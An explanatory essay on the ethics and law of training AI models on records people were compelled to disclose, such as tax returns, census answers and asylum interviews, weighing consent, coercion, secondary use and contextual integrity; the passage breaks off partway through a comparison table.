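# Training AI on data people were compelled to disclose

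## What compelled disclosure is and what training does with a record

Compelled disclosure means giving information under a legal duty backed by a penalty. People do it when they file a tax return, fill in a census form or answer a subpoena (an order to testify or hand over documents). Governments have collected enormous stores of records this way, and AI developers look for large, accurate datasets to train on. Should developers be allowed to use these records, and if so, should the rules differ from those for data people chose to give a service?

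Suppose a self-employed translator files a tax return that lists her income, her two children and a large medical bill. She then types the same figures into a commercial AI assistant and asks whether the bill is deductible. She had to give these facts to the tax office, but she could have kept them from the chatbot company. A developer proposes to train a model on both texts. Their content is the same, so any reason to treat the tax return differently must lie in how the tax office got it, what the office promised, or what people stand to lose.

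The proposal is plausible. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (March 2026), the White House asked Congress for money to make federal datasets accessible to industry and academia for training AI. It did not specify which datasets, so they could be satellite images or records about people.

### Degrees of compulsion

The *Privacy Act of 1974* requires a US federal agency that asks a person for information to state whether answering is mandatory or voluntary, what it mainly intends to do with the answer, and what happens to someone who doesn't provide it. The IRS, the federal tax agency, sorts requests into three classes, which are voluntary, "required to obtain a benefit" and mandatory. *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, uses the same classes and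 gives tax forms as an example of a mandatory collection and customer satisfaction surveys as an example of a voluntary one. A single form can include both mandatory and voluntary questions. For example, a taxpayer must complete every part of the return that applies, but may leave out a daytime phone number and an email address.

The penalties for breaking a legal duty to disclose vary a lot. Someone who files no tax return risks financial penalties and criminal prosecution, and the IRS may also raise their tax by disallowing deductions. Refusing to answer the census carries a fine of at most $100 under Title 13 of the U.S. Code. A refusal could also bring up to sixty days in prison until 1976, when Congress removed that penalty and, in the same act, added a rule that nobody has to disclose their religious beliefs.

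In conditional disclosure, people give information because something they can hardly do without depends on it, such as a visa, medical care or a call home from prison. No statute fines anyone for failing to apply for asylum. But US Citizenship and Immigration Services warns, in its 2020 instructions to the *Application for Asylum and for Withholding of Removal*, that an officer may dismiss the application of someone who misses the interview without excuse, and that the government may use anything on the form as evidence in removal proceedings, even if the applicant later withdraws the application. For a person who fears being sent home, that is much worse than the census fine, so a legal penalty is a poor measure of how much pressure someone is under.

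Sometimes the duty to disclose falls on a record holder, such as a doctor, employer, bank or agency, and the person the record describes does nothing. Employers report wages to the IRS, and doctors report certain infections to health authorities. Salon (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had served hundreds of subpoenas on companies including Google, Reddit, Discord and Meta. The companies may have handed over the names, email addresses, phone numbers and activity of users who had complained online about immigration enforcement. A subpoena could also oblige a chatbot company to hand over the chat that the translator volunteered to it. The Privacy Act requires a federal agency that releases someone's record under compulsory legal process to make reasonable efforts to notify that person once the process is public, but this requirement doesn't apply to chatbot companies.

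Volunteered data are information that a person gives to a service they could have declined to use, usually under its terms of service. How free that choice is varies. An employer may require staff to use an assistant, and people who cannot afford the paid version may have to accept different terms. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what AI vendors tell public-sector buyers, quotes a writing-assistant vendor that trains on a random sample of text from free individual accounts after de-identifying it.

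People may also volunteer something for one purpose and find it used for another decades later. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes how University of Washington researchers built MegaFace, a set of over 4 million face images for training facial recognition, partly from old photographs on the sharing site Flickr. They did not get explicit consent from the people who had posted them. In 2019 New York Times reporters traced pictures of young children in MegaFace to the original posters, many of them the children's parents, and none of them had known. The parents had chosen to post the pictures, but the children had no say, and philosophers disagree about whether such weak consent makes the pictures much different from a tax return.

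### Six kinds of record

Pressure is only one of the things that vary. Under US rules, six common kinds of record also differ in what the collector promises and in who gains from the collection. (A deposition is a witness's sworn answers to lawyers' questions, usually before trial.)

| Record | Who requires it | What refusal costs | What people hear about its use | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
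| Tax return | Congress, through the IRS | Penalties, possible prosecution, a higher tax bill | Confidential, for running the tax system, with listed exceptions | The public, through revenue |
| Census form | Congress, through the Census Bureau | A fine of up to $100 | Statistics only, never against the respondent | The public, since seats in Congress and funding follow the count |
| Deposition | A party to a lawsuit, with the court behind it | Contempt of court, which can mean a fine or jail | Nothing by default; a judge may restrict use | The parties, and the public interest in correct judgments |
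| Asylum interview | The government, as a condition of protection | Dismissal of the claim, possibly removal | Confidential without written consent, with wide exceptions | The applicant, if the claim succeeds |
| Medical record | The doctor, as a condition of good care; the law, for notifiable diagnoses | Worse care or none | Limits on disclosure under health-privacy law | The patient first, then other patients |
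| Chatbot conversation | Nobody | Doing without the service | Whatever the company's terms allow, sometimes including training | The user and the company |

The census promise is the strictest. Under the law reproduced on the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page, officials may use answers only for the statistical purposes for which people supplied them. Even the copy of a census report that a business keeps in its own files is immune from legal process. According to the bureau's *How We Protect Your Information*, an employee who breaks these rules faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

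Tax secrecy is looser. Returns are confidential by default, but the IRS says it may share them with the Justice Department, states, child support agencies, treaty partners abroad, and agencies that enforce non-tax criminal laws or combat terrorism. Asylum records have the widest exceptions. The regulation, published in the eCFR as *Disclosure to third parties*, generally requires the applicant's written consent. But it exempts disclosure to officials who need the information for any federal investigation, criminal or civil, and lets staff of five departments share it whenever they need it "for an official purpose".

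Few of the people who wrote these rules had AI in mind. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, convened twelve experts on privacy and AI for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GAO reported that most existing US privacy laws, including HIPAA, the main health-privacy statute, do not explicitly address AI. Lawyers therefore have to rely on general wording when they argue about whether a promise of confidentiality covers training.

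### How training uses a record

Training means adjusting a model's numerical weights so that its outputs fit a body of data. The developer first turns each record into an example, which pairs an input with the output the model should produce. For a tax return, the input might be income and the output might be the tax owed.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the mechanism. Let it compute tax as *w* × income, in thousands of dollars, with *w* starting at 0.20. The translator's return shows an income of 50 and tax of 12. The model's output is 0.20 × 50 = 10, which is 2 too low, so the squared error is 4. The training software then works out how the error changes as *w* changes. That slope is 2 × (10 − 12) × 50 = −200, and the software moves *w* a small step against it:

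new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.0001, *w* goes from 0.20 to 0.22. The output rises to 11 and the squared error falls to 1. The next person's return then changes *w* again.

After a million returns, *w* reflects all of them, and nobody can identify the part that came from the translator. Language models work on the same principle with billions of weights. Their examples are stretches of text, their output is a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. With so many weights, a large model can store more than averages, and it sometimes retains a particular record closely enough that someone can extract it. Researchers call this memorisation.

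The finished model is a file of weights. Its developer can copy it, sell access to it, or license it to another company to train further for a new task, all without passing on the tax returns. A restriction that covers only the returns may therefore not apply to the file, even though the returns influenced the weights.

A record is hard to remove from a trained model. Deleting the translator's return from the tax database doesn't change the model's weights, and the weights contain no row for her that could be deleted. The sure way to remove her return's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods exist, but it is difficult to verify that they worked. The experts GAO convened listed this persistence of data among ten privacy risks of AI.

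She would also struggle to find out whether her return was in the training data. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, requires organisations that collect people's data to tell them why at the time. But according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), no current policy requires developers to let people check whether a model was trained on their data.

### Testing, look-up and matching

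"Using the data for AI" can mean several things besides training. One is testing, in which a developer runs a finished model on records for which the developer already has the right answers, and counts the mistakes. Testing doesn't change the model's weights, so the model contains nothing new afterwards. The developer still sees the records, however, and some people may object to that alone.

In look-up, software fetches a record when someone asks a question and places it in the model's input beside the question. The answer can repeat the record exactly, which a model trained on the record does only sometimes. Again the weights do not change, and once the agency deletes the record, the software can no longer fetch it. *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* (Guariglia and Trujillo, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raises concerns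 about look-up in a "searchable, or perhaps AI-queryable, super database" of federal records. Records that officials type or paste into an assistant raise similar issues. *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) covers a dispute in Massachusetts, where advocates doubted the security of residents' data passing through the state's AI assistant. Records used in these ways can still become training data if the company behind the assistant logs them and later trains on the logs.

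Matching means comparing two databases to find the same person in both, and it may not involve an AI model. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Sharing Taxpayer Info With ICE Is a Data Governance Issue* (2026), by the law professor Andrew Leahey, discusses an inspector general's report on one large match. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent the IRS requests tied to 1.2 million records, and the IRS returned last-known addresses for nearly 47,000 people. The inspector general found that the automated process could not match records "accurately and consistently", partly because ICE's data were badly formatted.

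A match like this immediately affects a named person, because an enforcement agency now has an address for them, possibly the wrong one. Training has no such direct effect. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a legal and technical study of a huge image dataset scraped from the web, argues that training on the images does not itself decide anything about the people in them, so it does not directly trigger the GDPR's article on automated decisions. The effects of training depend on how someone later uses the model, and they can reach people whose records were never in the data.

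Public disputes often fail to distinguish these uses. In March 2025 Stanger wrote about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which had gained access to at least seven sensitive federal databases. She raised the possibility that the data would be used to train a private company's AI systems, and the White House press secretary denied that the data were being used to train Elon Musk's models. Training requires access, but so do look-up and matching, so proof of access does little to show how the data were used. Official documents can be just as vague. Axios (2025) reported that an IRS agreement to share data with DHS requires disclosure to the IRS Office of Safeguards when tax information is used "for AI purposes", but does not elaborate. That phrase could cover any of the four uses.

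### Secondary use and de-identification

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. GAO's experts gave the example of health data collected by a hospital for patient care and then used to train models for other applications. On its website, GAO also gives the example of businesses using information from tax returns to market products at specific prices.

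Training is not always a secondary use. If the IRS trains a model on tax returns to catch arithmetic errors in later returns, it is arguably still doing what it collected the returns for. A company that trains a general chatbot on the same returns is putting them to a secondary use. If the translator's chatbot company named training as a purpose in its terms, training on her chat is one of the original purposes, even if she didn't read that part.

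Many secondary uses are also lawful and routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* explains that researchers can get access to certain restricted census data. The Privacy Act lets agencies disclose records without consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose of collection. GAO's experts worried about this clause in particular, because agencies have considerable discretion over what qualifies and could stretch it to cover AI.

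A common safeguard for secondary use is de-identification, which means removing names and other direct identifiers, such as tax numbers, from records. The Privacy Act, for example, lets an agency release records for statistical research if they are not individually identifiable and the recipient promises in writing to use them for nothing else. But de-identified data may still be traceable. A tax return without a name still shows a translator with two children, a certain income and an unusually large medical bill, which could be enough to identify the person in a small town. GAO's experts warned that AI makes such tracing easier because it can cross-reference several datasets that each look anonymous. A developer could blur the income and drop the medical bill, but the same experts pointed out that a model for health or finance needs accurate and often intimate details to predict anything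 useful.

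## Consent: does it matter that people had no choice?

The translator chose to tell the chatbot about her medical bill, but she had to tell the tax office. Most people would say this difference matters morally. Knowing what consent does and when it fails helps us judge whether it also matters for training AI.

### What consent does

Someone who consents to an act waives their right against it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. If the friend says yes, the traveller no longer owes it to her to leave the car alone. Taking it may still be wrong for another reason, for example because her family badly needs it that week. Renzo thinks people have this power to waive their rights because it helps them run their own lives. They can agree to surgery, or let a neighbour in to water the plants,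 without being wronged.

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophy paper, valid consent requires competence, voluntariness and a fairly minimal kind of understanding. The person must know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, does not count consent as voluntary if it is obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. *The Scope of Consent* stresses that consent is also limited in scope. For example, letting a neighbour in to water the plants does not give her permission to read the post.

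When the translator typed her question, she let the company read it in order to answer it. Whether she also let the company train on it depends on what the terms included and whether she knew she was agreeing to anything. People can argue about the scope of her consent because she arguably gave some.

Her tax return isn't a weaker version of this. She never waived anything, because the tax office didn't need her permission, so there is no consent whose scope could stretch to training. If anyone may train on her return, the permission has to come from somewhere else. (The IRS could add an optional box asking taxpayers to allow training, with no penalty for leaving it blank. A tick in that box could be perfectly good consent, even on a form that is otherwise mandatory.)

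### Is a tax form coercive?

The modern debate about coercion goes back to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q if and only if:

- P aims to keep Q from doing something;
- P communicates a claim to Q;
- the claim indicates that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it;
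- Q finds the claim credible;
- Q doesn't do it;
- part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Here P is the state, and the forbidden act is failing to file a return. If the translator files partly because she fears the penalty, her case meets all six conditions for coercion. If her neighbour files purely out of civic duty, his case fails the last condition, so the same law has not coerced him. This makes it hard to base a rule about data on coercion, because the IRS cannot tell which returns came from people who feared the penalty.

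Nozick also distinguished threats from offers. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would make someone worse off than some baseline, and otherwise an offer. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* is still the standard starting point, used the moral baseline. He argued that a proposal coerces someone only if it would leave her worse off than she ought to be, typically by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

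An ordinary tax law doesn't coerce by this test, because people who evade a fair tax have no right to escape the penalty. Other philosophers find that odd. Kiener reports in *Coercion* that they think a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does, although only the officer does so legitimately.

It matters little here who is right, because both sides need to know whether the state is entitled to make this threat, and that depends on what the threat is for. If Congress fined people for refusing to send their diaries to a chatbot developer, Wertheimer could call it coercion and his opponents could call it unjustified coercion, but they would be objecting to the same thing.

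The baseline for comparison matters more when people must disclose data to get something than when they are simply required to disclose it. Suppose an official tells an asylum applicant that the government will hear her claim only if a contractor may train a model on her interview. Compared with getting no hearing, this looks like an offer. But if she is entitled to a hearing anyway, it is a threat to withhold one. Asking her what happened to her is different from asking her to allow training, because nobody can decide her claim without her answer.

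The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive when the person making it also blocks better options, like an employer who offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island and prevents the building of boats. A prison that allows only recorded calls home is in a similar position, although it may have good security reasons for banning other calls.

### The argument from limited authority

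If legal compulsion can be legitimate, the case against reuse can't simply be that people had no choice. A better version starts from the reason the state was allowed to compel them:

1. A state that compels people to disclose information needs a justification.
2. For each collection, the justification is a specific public purpose, such as working out how much tax people owe.
3. That justification covers uses that serve the purpose, and no others.
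4. Training a model for something else doesn't serve the purpose.
5. So anyone who wants to train such a model on the information needs a new justification.

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Canadian members of parliament that people are required to pay their taxes and hand over the information needed for that, but that this doesn't let the government do "whatever the heck you want with it" (testimony published on openparliament.ca). Her point is central here, but she treats it as a basic principle of data protection and doesn't derive it from anything deeper, so its premises are worth checking one at a time.

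Premise 1, that compulsion needs a justification, is the safest. Even Kant, who thought rights could not be secure without a coercive state, regarded coercion as a hindrance to freedom that is acceptable when it prevents other such hindrances. One objection draws on the philosopher Craig Carr, who compares some threats to a coach's threat to pull a player out of the game unless she sticks to the game plan. Carr doesn't think this reduces the player's freedom in any interesting sense, and perhaps paying taxes is likewise just part of being a citizen. But the coach has this power because the team needs organising, and it wouldn't extend to benching a player for refusing to wash the coach's car. So even on Carr's view, the power to threaten is limited by its purpose.

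People can describe a purpose as broadly as they like, which is a problem for premise 2. Locke wrote that political power exists "only for the public good". If the public good is also the purpose of a tax return, training any useful model on the return serves its original purpose and needs no new justification.

A stricter test is whether the state could have demanded the same information, under the same penalty, for the new use alone. It can demand the details of the translator's medical bill because her deduction depends on them. Most people would say it could not fine her for refusing to send them to a chatbot company. The answer is less obvious for a model that detects disease outbreaks, since the law already requires doctors to report some infections. The test doesn't settle every case, but it prevents a vague phrase like "the public good" from justifying every new use.

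Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. The state also takes people's money under threat of penalty, and few people think it must justify the original tax again each time a legislature moves funds from roads to schools. The same might be true of information. The natural reply is that a record, unlike a dollar, still describes the person who supplied it, and someone can use it against her. That is a good reply for look-up and matching, where an official ends up with a named person's details, but it is weaker for training. If nothing in the finished model can be traced to the translator, using her return may affect her about as little as spending her dollar.

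If officials told a taxpayer what her information was for, they should keep their word, but so should a chatbot company that promised not to train on her messages. A promise is a reason to limit reuse of both texts, so it can't be what makes the tax return special. The remaining argument is that a power to threaten people is dangerous enough to need tight limits, even when a particular extension of it would be harmless. That is a reasonable view about how to restrain governments, but it doesn't show that each new use wrongs each taxpayer.

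Premise 4 holds for a general chatbot but not for a model that checks the arithmetic in tax returns. An agency could license the tax model to a company that turns it into a general chatbot, so checking the premise only at the time of training isn't enough.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion doesn't require anyone to get the translator's consent, and it doesn't rule out a good new justification for reuse. Supporters of reuse have offered several arguments that would either provide one or make the contrast with volunteered data irrelevant.

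### Nobody reads the terms

Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, argues that most consent in privacy law is a fiction. This casts doubt on the contrast with chatbot companies, which assumes that people consent to what those companies do with their messages. In the United States, a company usually posts a notice and treats anyone who doesn't opt out as having agreed. Solove cites an estimate that reading every relevant notice would take a person more than 200 hours a year, and a study in which requiring people to click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only 1%. Another study, of 122 leading websites, found that every one reserved the right to change its terms unilaterally. European law asks for an active and informed choice, which Solove considers much better. But people click through those requests too, and even experts can't fully predict what algorithms will do with the data.

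In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Communications of the ACM), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argue that better notices wouldn't help. A notice simple enough to understand leaves out details that matter, and one that includes them all would confuse even sophisticated users. Companies also can't describe uses that nobody has thought of yet, and much of the value of large datasets lies in those uses. So if the translator knew nothing about training when she typed her question, she didn't consent to it, just as she didn't when she filed her tax return. Why, then, should a developer be free to use her question but not her tax return?

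This seriously weakens the simple claim that chatbot users agreed and taxpayers didn't. But it doesn't show that developers may use both groups' text. If neither group really consented, perhaps developers need a better justification for using either. Solove proposes something similar. He wants the law to keep privacy consent, since some people gladly trade data for free services, but to treat it as "murky" and let it authorise only a weak licence. Companies relying on it would have a duty to obtain it appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risk. Nissenbaum's own theory, contextual integrity, gives consent a smaller role and relies more on the norms of the setting in which people shared the information.

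Unclear consent is also not quite the same as no consent. The translator could have left the medical bill out of her question, rounded the figure, or asked a friend instead. She may not have thought of these options, but nobody would have fined her for choosing one.

### A duty to contribute

Perhaps consent doesn't matter, because people ought to contribute their data anyway. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, start from Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by must save the child if doing so would only muddy their clothes. They define this duty of easy rescue as a duty to act whenever the action burdens us little and benefits someone else greatly. They then extend it to groups, so that if many people can together produce a large benefit with little burden to each, each of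 them ought to contribute.

They argue that health records fit this pattern because the data has already been collected and the main remaining downside is the risk of a leak. They estimate that a person in the United States has about a 0.02% chance each year of having their record leaked by a healthcare provider, compared with a 0.7% chance of being injured on the road. They call the leak estimate very rough, and it covers leaks of all kinds, an unknown share of which come from research.

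Supporters of reuse also worry that research suffers when people can refuse. In one review, only about half of patients consented to having their records used, and those who refused differed from the rest in ways researchers may not be able to correct for. When a cancer registry in Hamburg began requiring consent, registrations fell by 70%. This gives supporters one of their best arguments for using compelled data in particular. A tax database or population register is valuable partly because nobody could opt out, so a model trained on it is less likely to overlook the people who tend to refuse.

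Ethics committees can already waive consent for some studies when asking everyone would be impracticable. Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, go further in one respect and would drop the impracticability condition for records from public health systems. They see these records as a public resource, since the records cover nearly everyone, help answer important questions, and were produced by staff and systems the public paid for. If that is right, the usual ranking is reversed, and there is a stronger case for reusing the translator's tax return, which public officials collected and stored, than for reusing her chat with a private company.

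Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, replies that the duty in this argument isn't a duty of rescue. Singer's duty is to prevent harm. A duty to provide any large benefit that requires little sacrifice would oblige a passer-by to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing in the pond. Research may also prevent no harm, because many studies find nothing new or never reach patients. Someone who wants to prevent harm could give blood or donate to famine relief instead. Ploug concludes that people have at most an imperfect duty to take part in research: they ought to help others in some way but may choose how. He also thinks the risks go beyond leaks, since patients may lose trust in their doctors and tell them less, and some groups may suffer stigma.

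A 2022 paper, *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development by sharing electronic health records?*, sets out a version of the rescue rule with strict conditions. It applies in accident-like situations, where someone faces a high risk of serious loss that only immediate action can prevent. The rescuer must be part of the situation and able to help, nobody else can be better placed to help, and helping must not require giving up anything equally important. A doctor on a plane meets these conditions when another passenger has a heart attack, but a taxpayer whose return might slightly improve a model does not.

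Ploug is right that easy rescue can't justify the duty on its own, but Ballantyne and Schaefer also rely on other grounds, such as fairness to the earlier patients whose data produced today's treatments. People also accept jury service, which doesn't involve rescuing anyone. The limits that supporters place on the duty are more serious. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would generally still ask for consent where the risk is more than minimal, and they exclude research without significant public value. Ballantyne and Schaefer confine their proposal to health research in the public interest. A cancer model could meet these conditions. To extend the duty to a general chatbot, someone would have to show that it brings a comparable benefit and needs these particular records.

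### Can a legislature agree for everyone?

Most people think a legislature can impose a tax without each taxpayer's consent. By the same reasoning, it seems that the legislature that made the translator file her return could also pass a law allowing developers to train on it. If its authority is enough to justify the penalty, it seems more than enough to justify a second use that may do her no harm. Requiring individual consent would also let each person benefit from the resulting models while leaving others to supply the data. Ballantyne and Schaefer think their proposal needs broad public support because it bypasses individual consent, so they favour legislation over a quiet change in regulations. They cite care.data, a plan to widen research access to patient records that the UK government shelved after a public backlash.

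A defender of limited authority can accept most of this. A new law, passed after open debate, is a natural way to provide the new justification that the argument requires, but an agency does not provide it by stretching an old phrase like "routine use".

However, the translator can decide whether the deduction is worth claiming only if Congress passes the law before she files. If the law passes ten years later, she has already disclosed the medical bill and can't take it back. Some legislatures reduce this problem with a statutory opt-out, which lets people object after they have disclosed their data.

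A vote shows that the right body made the decision, but that body may still have decided badly. This worry is greatest for people who had no vote. Asylum applicants and most people in American prisons can't vote in US federal elections, yet the government holds unusually revealing records about both groups. It is hard to say that Congress agreed on their behalf as it did for the translator.

### One return in a million

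Suppose a million people's returns go into the one-weight tax model. Everyone else has an income of $50,000 and owes $11,000, so their returns alone would set *w* at 0.22. The translator has the same income but owes $12,000, which is a ratio of 0.24. Fitting the model to all million returns gives

*w* = (999,999 × 0.22 + 0.24) / 1,000,000 = 0.22000002

Including her data changes the model's output for a $50,000 income by a tenth of a cent, so it is hard to see what she could complain about. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a related problem for consent. Refusing becomes less useful to any one person as the people who do agree come closer to a representative sample. The retailer Target studied the few customers who had joined its baby shower registry to learn which purchases suggest pregnancy, then looked for the same purchases among everyone else. A customer therefore gained little by not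 telling Target she was pregnant.

People can have a claim over something even if they don't suffer when others ignore the claim. A stranger needs permission to walk through someone's garden, even if they leave no trace. Writing about consent, Renzo similarly says that people care whether others wrong them, even when they have no other interest in what those others do.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the duty to contribute. If the translator's return makes no difference to the model, leaving it out doesn't reduce the model's benefits, and the developer loses nothing by letting her opt out. Supporters of reuse can answer that the benefit comes from a million people acting together. That is true, but then they should also add up the risks to those million people, because a tiny risk to each can mean that a few hundred come to harm.

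The arithmetic covers only a simple model and a fairly ordinary record. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that people with very rare diseases are easier to pick out of a dataset. A large model can memorise an unusual record, which may make a considerable difference to the person it describes.

Target's method suggests that individual consent cannot protect people from a model's inferences. Even if a taxpayer opts out, the model can still estimate her income from her neighbours' returns. If that worries her, she needs a rule about which models developers may build and how people may use them.

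### Private profit

Many people who would accept a government health model would object if a company got rich from the same records. The company would profit from information that nobody was allowed to withhold, while its competitors have to buy data or persuade people to provide it. The people in the records did the paperwork and bear the risk, and some of them may be unable to afford the product. Ballantyne and Schaefer's conditions for skipping consent include a ban on patenting or commercialising the results, which would exclude nearly every model a company trains to sell.

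Critics find that too strict, because companies profit from public resources all the time. Delivery firms use public roads, and farmers use public weather forecasts to grow the crops they sell. Few people object, because everyone else can use these resources too and the companies pay taxes. So perhaps public benefit or payment could remove the unfairness. A government could require the developer to release the weights to everyone or supply public hospitals for free, or it could charge a fee. If a company paid $50 million for access to 150 million returns, the fee would be about 33 cents a return. Posting the translator a cheque for 33 cents would make little sense, but the treasury could spend the total on something she uses.

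Charging the company a fee deals with the complaint that it got something for nothing. It doesn't help a person who would have refused at any price, perhaps because she objects to what the model is for. A fee also gives an agency that earns money from its records a reason to ask more questions than it needs, and people would have to answer them. Giving the money to another part of government would weaken that incentive. A rule that the public gets the model itself might weaken it further.

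### What still separates the two kinds of data

The most obvious remaining difference is that people can stop using a chatbot if they dislike the company's terms, but they can't stop filing taxes if they dislike the IRS's. This is a matter of degree, since an employee whose company requires an AI assistant may have less freedom to leave than someone applying for a tourist visa. But the difference is real for most people in most cases, whether or not they have read the terms.

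People rarely discuss the duty to be truthful, which may matter just as much. The translator can give the chatbot a false name, change the figures or pretend to ask for a friend, but she signs her tax return under penalties of perjury. The law thus takes away the ordinary ways people protect themselves when they don't trust a listener. It does this to make the records accurate, and that accuracy also makes them attractive for training.

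A taxpayer can't bargain with the tax office over how it uses her data. She can't negotiate with a chatbot company either, as Solove's account of take-it-or-leave-it contracts shows, but a company that loses enough customers over its training policy may change it, and a rival may advertise a better one. Taxpayers can't switch to another tax office, so they can only apply political pressure, and asylum applicants and prisoners can apply little of that.

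These differences affect who should have to justify their position. A company that trains on the translator's chat can point to something she did that looks like permission, and a critic then has to explain why it wasn't enough. Under Solove's approach the critic would often succeed, because murky consent could always be found invalid. She did nothing that looks like permission for the tax return, so whoever wants to train on it has to justify doing so. They could show that the model serves the purpose for which the state collected the return, or a new purpose important enough that the state could have demanded the same information for it alone.

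## Contextual integrity: judging training by the norms under which data were given

Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, developed contextual integrity to explain why people object to some uses of information and accept others. Consent matters in her theory, but only as one of many conditions under which people share information. *Privacy*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives the example of medical records. Many patients wouldn't mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor but would be unhappy if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The records are the same in both cases, so the patients must be objecting to who gets them and on what terms.

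Nissenbaum introduced the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), an article about public surveillance. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice" and argued that each social context has its own norms about what information people may gather and how they may pass it on. A context is a part of social life, such as health care or education, with its own roles, activities and purposes. Her 2010 book *Privacy in Context* defines privacy as a right to have information about us flow, for the most part, as we have good reason to expect, rather than as a right to secrecy or to control information.

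### The five parameters

Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, write a norm as five parameters: the sender (*s*), the recipient (*r*), the subject (*u*), the type of information (*a*), and the transmission principle (*t*), which is the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient. In their example, a family doctor may send a specialist a patient's medical record when the patient asks for a referral.

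When the translator files her tax return, the parameters are:

- sender: the translator;
- recipient: the IRS;
- subject: the translator and, in part, her two children;
- type of information: income, dependants, a medical bill;
- transmission principle: the law compels her to provide it, and the IRS must keep it confidential.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that a description that omits any of the five parameters of a data flow is ambiguous. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, find this mistake in companies such as OpenAI and Clearview AI, which have defended their data collection by calling the data "publicly available". That phrase describes the information but leaves out the recipient and the conditions. A witness can expect a few curious visitors to read testimony kept in a courthouse file, but a developer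 copying every file in the country is a different flow.

### Compulsion as a transmission principle

Nissenbaum's book lists compulsion as a transmission principle alongside confidentiality, reciprocity, entitlement and need. Her 2019 article adds "required by law" and "coerced", and gives the IRS's demand to know people's earnings as an example of an appropriate flow. In her view, taxpayers lose no privacy when they file, so the government doesn't need to justify a loss by appealing to the public good. This view is more favorable to the tax office than the argument from limited authority, under which the state must justify every compelled disclosure.

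But a norm allows compulsion only in combination with the other four parameters. The translator must tell the IRS about her income, but that doesn't oblige her to tell anyone else. Nissenbaum gives the hypothetical example of the Census Bureau handing raw answers to the immigration authorities. The answers and the people they describe stay the same, but the recipient is new and the bureau has broken confidentiality, so Nissenbaum counts the transfer as a violation unless someone can justify it.

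Compelled disclosure can come with a duty to publish, though. In Benthall and Cummings's analysis of the census, the law requires people to answer and requires the bureau to publish population tables, provided nobody can identify an individual from them. By analogy, a norm could allow a model trained on compelled data if the model revealed no more about each person than a published table does.

The translator's chat is harder to judge. If the chatbot company trains on it, the recipient stays the same, and people may not yet have settled expectations about what such companies do next. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that norms don't cover every flow, which leaves some cases indeterminate. Compelled data often have clearer norms, because a legislature had to write down who could see the data. But a law is only evidence of a norm. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025), a paper on how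 AI researchers use the theory, points out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Similarly, a statute that let the IRS sell tax returns wouldn't by itself make the sale appropriate.

### The two-stage test

In the first stage of Nissenbaum's test, an evaluator compares a new practice with the established norms of the setting. If any parameter departs from those norms, the practice is a prima facie violation. Nissenbaum favors established norms at this stage because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise between many interests.

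Supporters of the new practice can still justify it in the second stage by showing that it is morally better than the old one. The evaluator considers who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness and freedom, and finally how well each practice serves the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum thinks privacy debates usually miss this last step. If patients fear that their records will reach the wrong people, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's. The same reasoning can count against a patient's wishes. In her book, Nissenbaum accepts laws that make doctors report certain diseases, because stopping an epidemic is part of the purpose of health care.

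### Three cases

The table compares three proposals with the flows that people originally took part in.

| Parameter | Tax authority's audit model | Commercial language model | Asylum-interview summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Taxpayer, as before | The IRS instead of the taxpayer | Applicant, as before |
| Recipient | The IRS, as before | A private developer, and perhaps its customers | The asylum agency, as before, unless a contractor trains the tool |
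| Subject | Taxpayer and family, as before | Taxpayer and family, as before | Applicant, relatives and others in the story, as before |
| Type of information | The return, plus a new audit score | The return, perhaps without names | The interview, plus a new summary |
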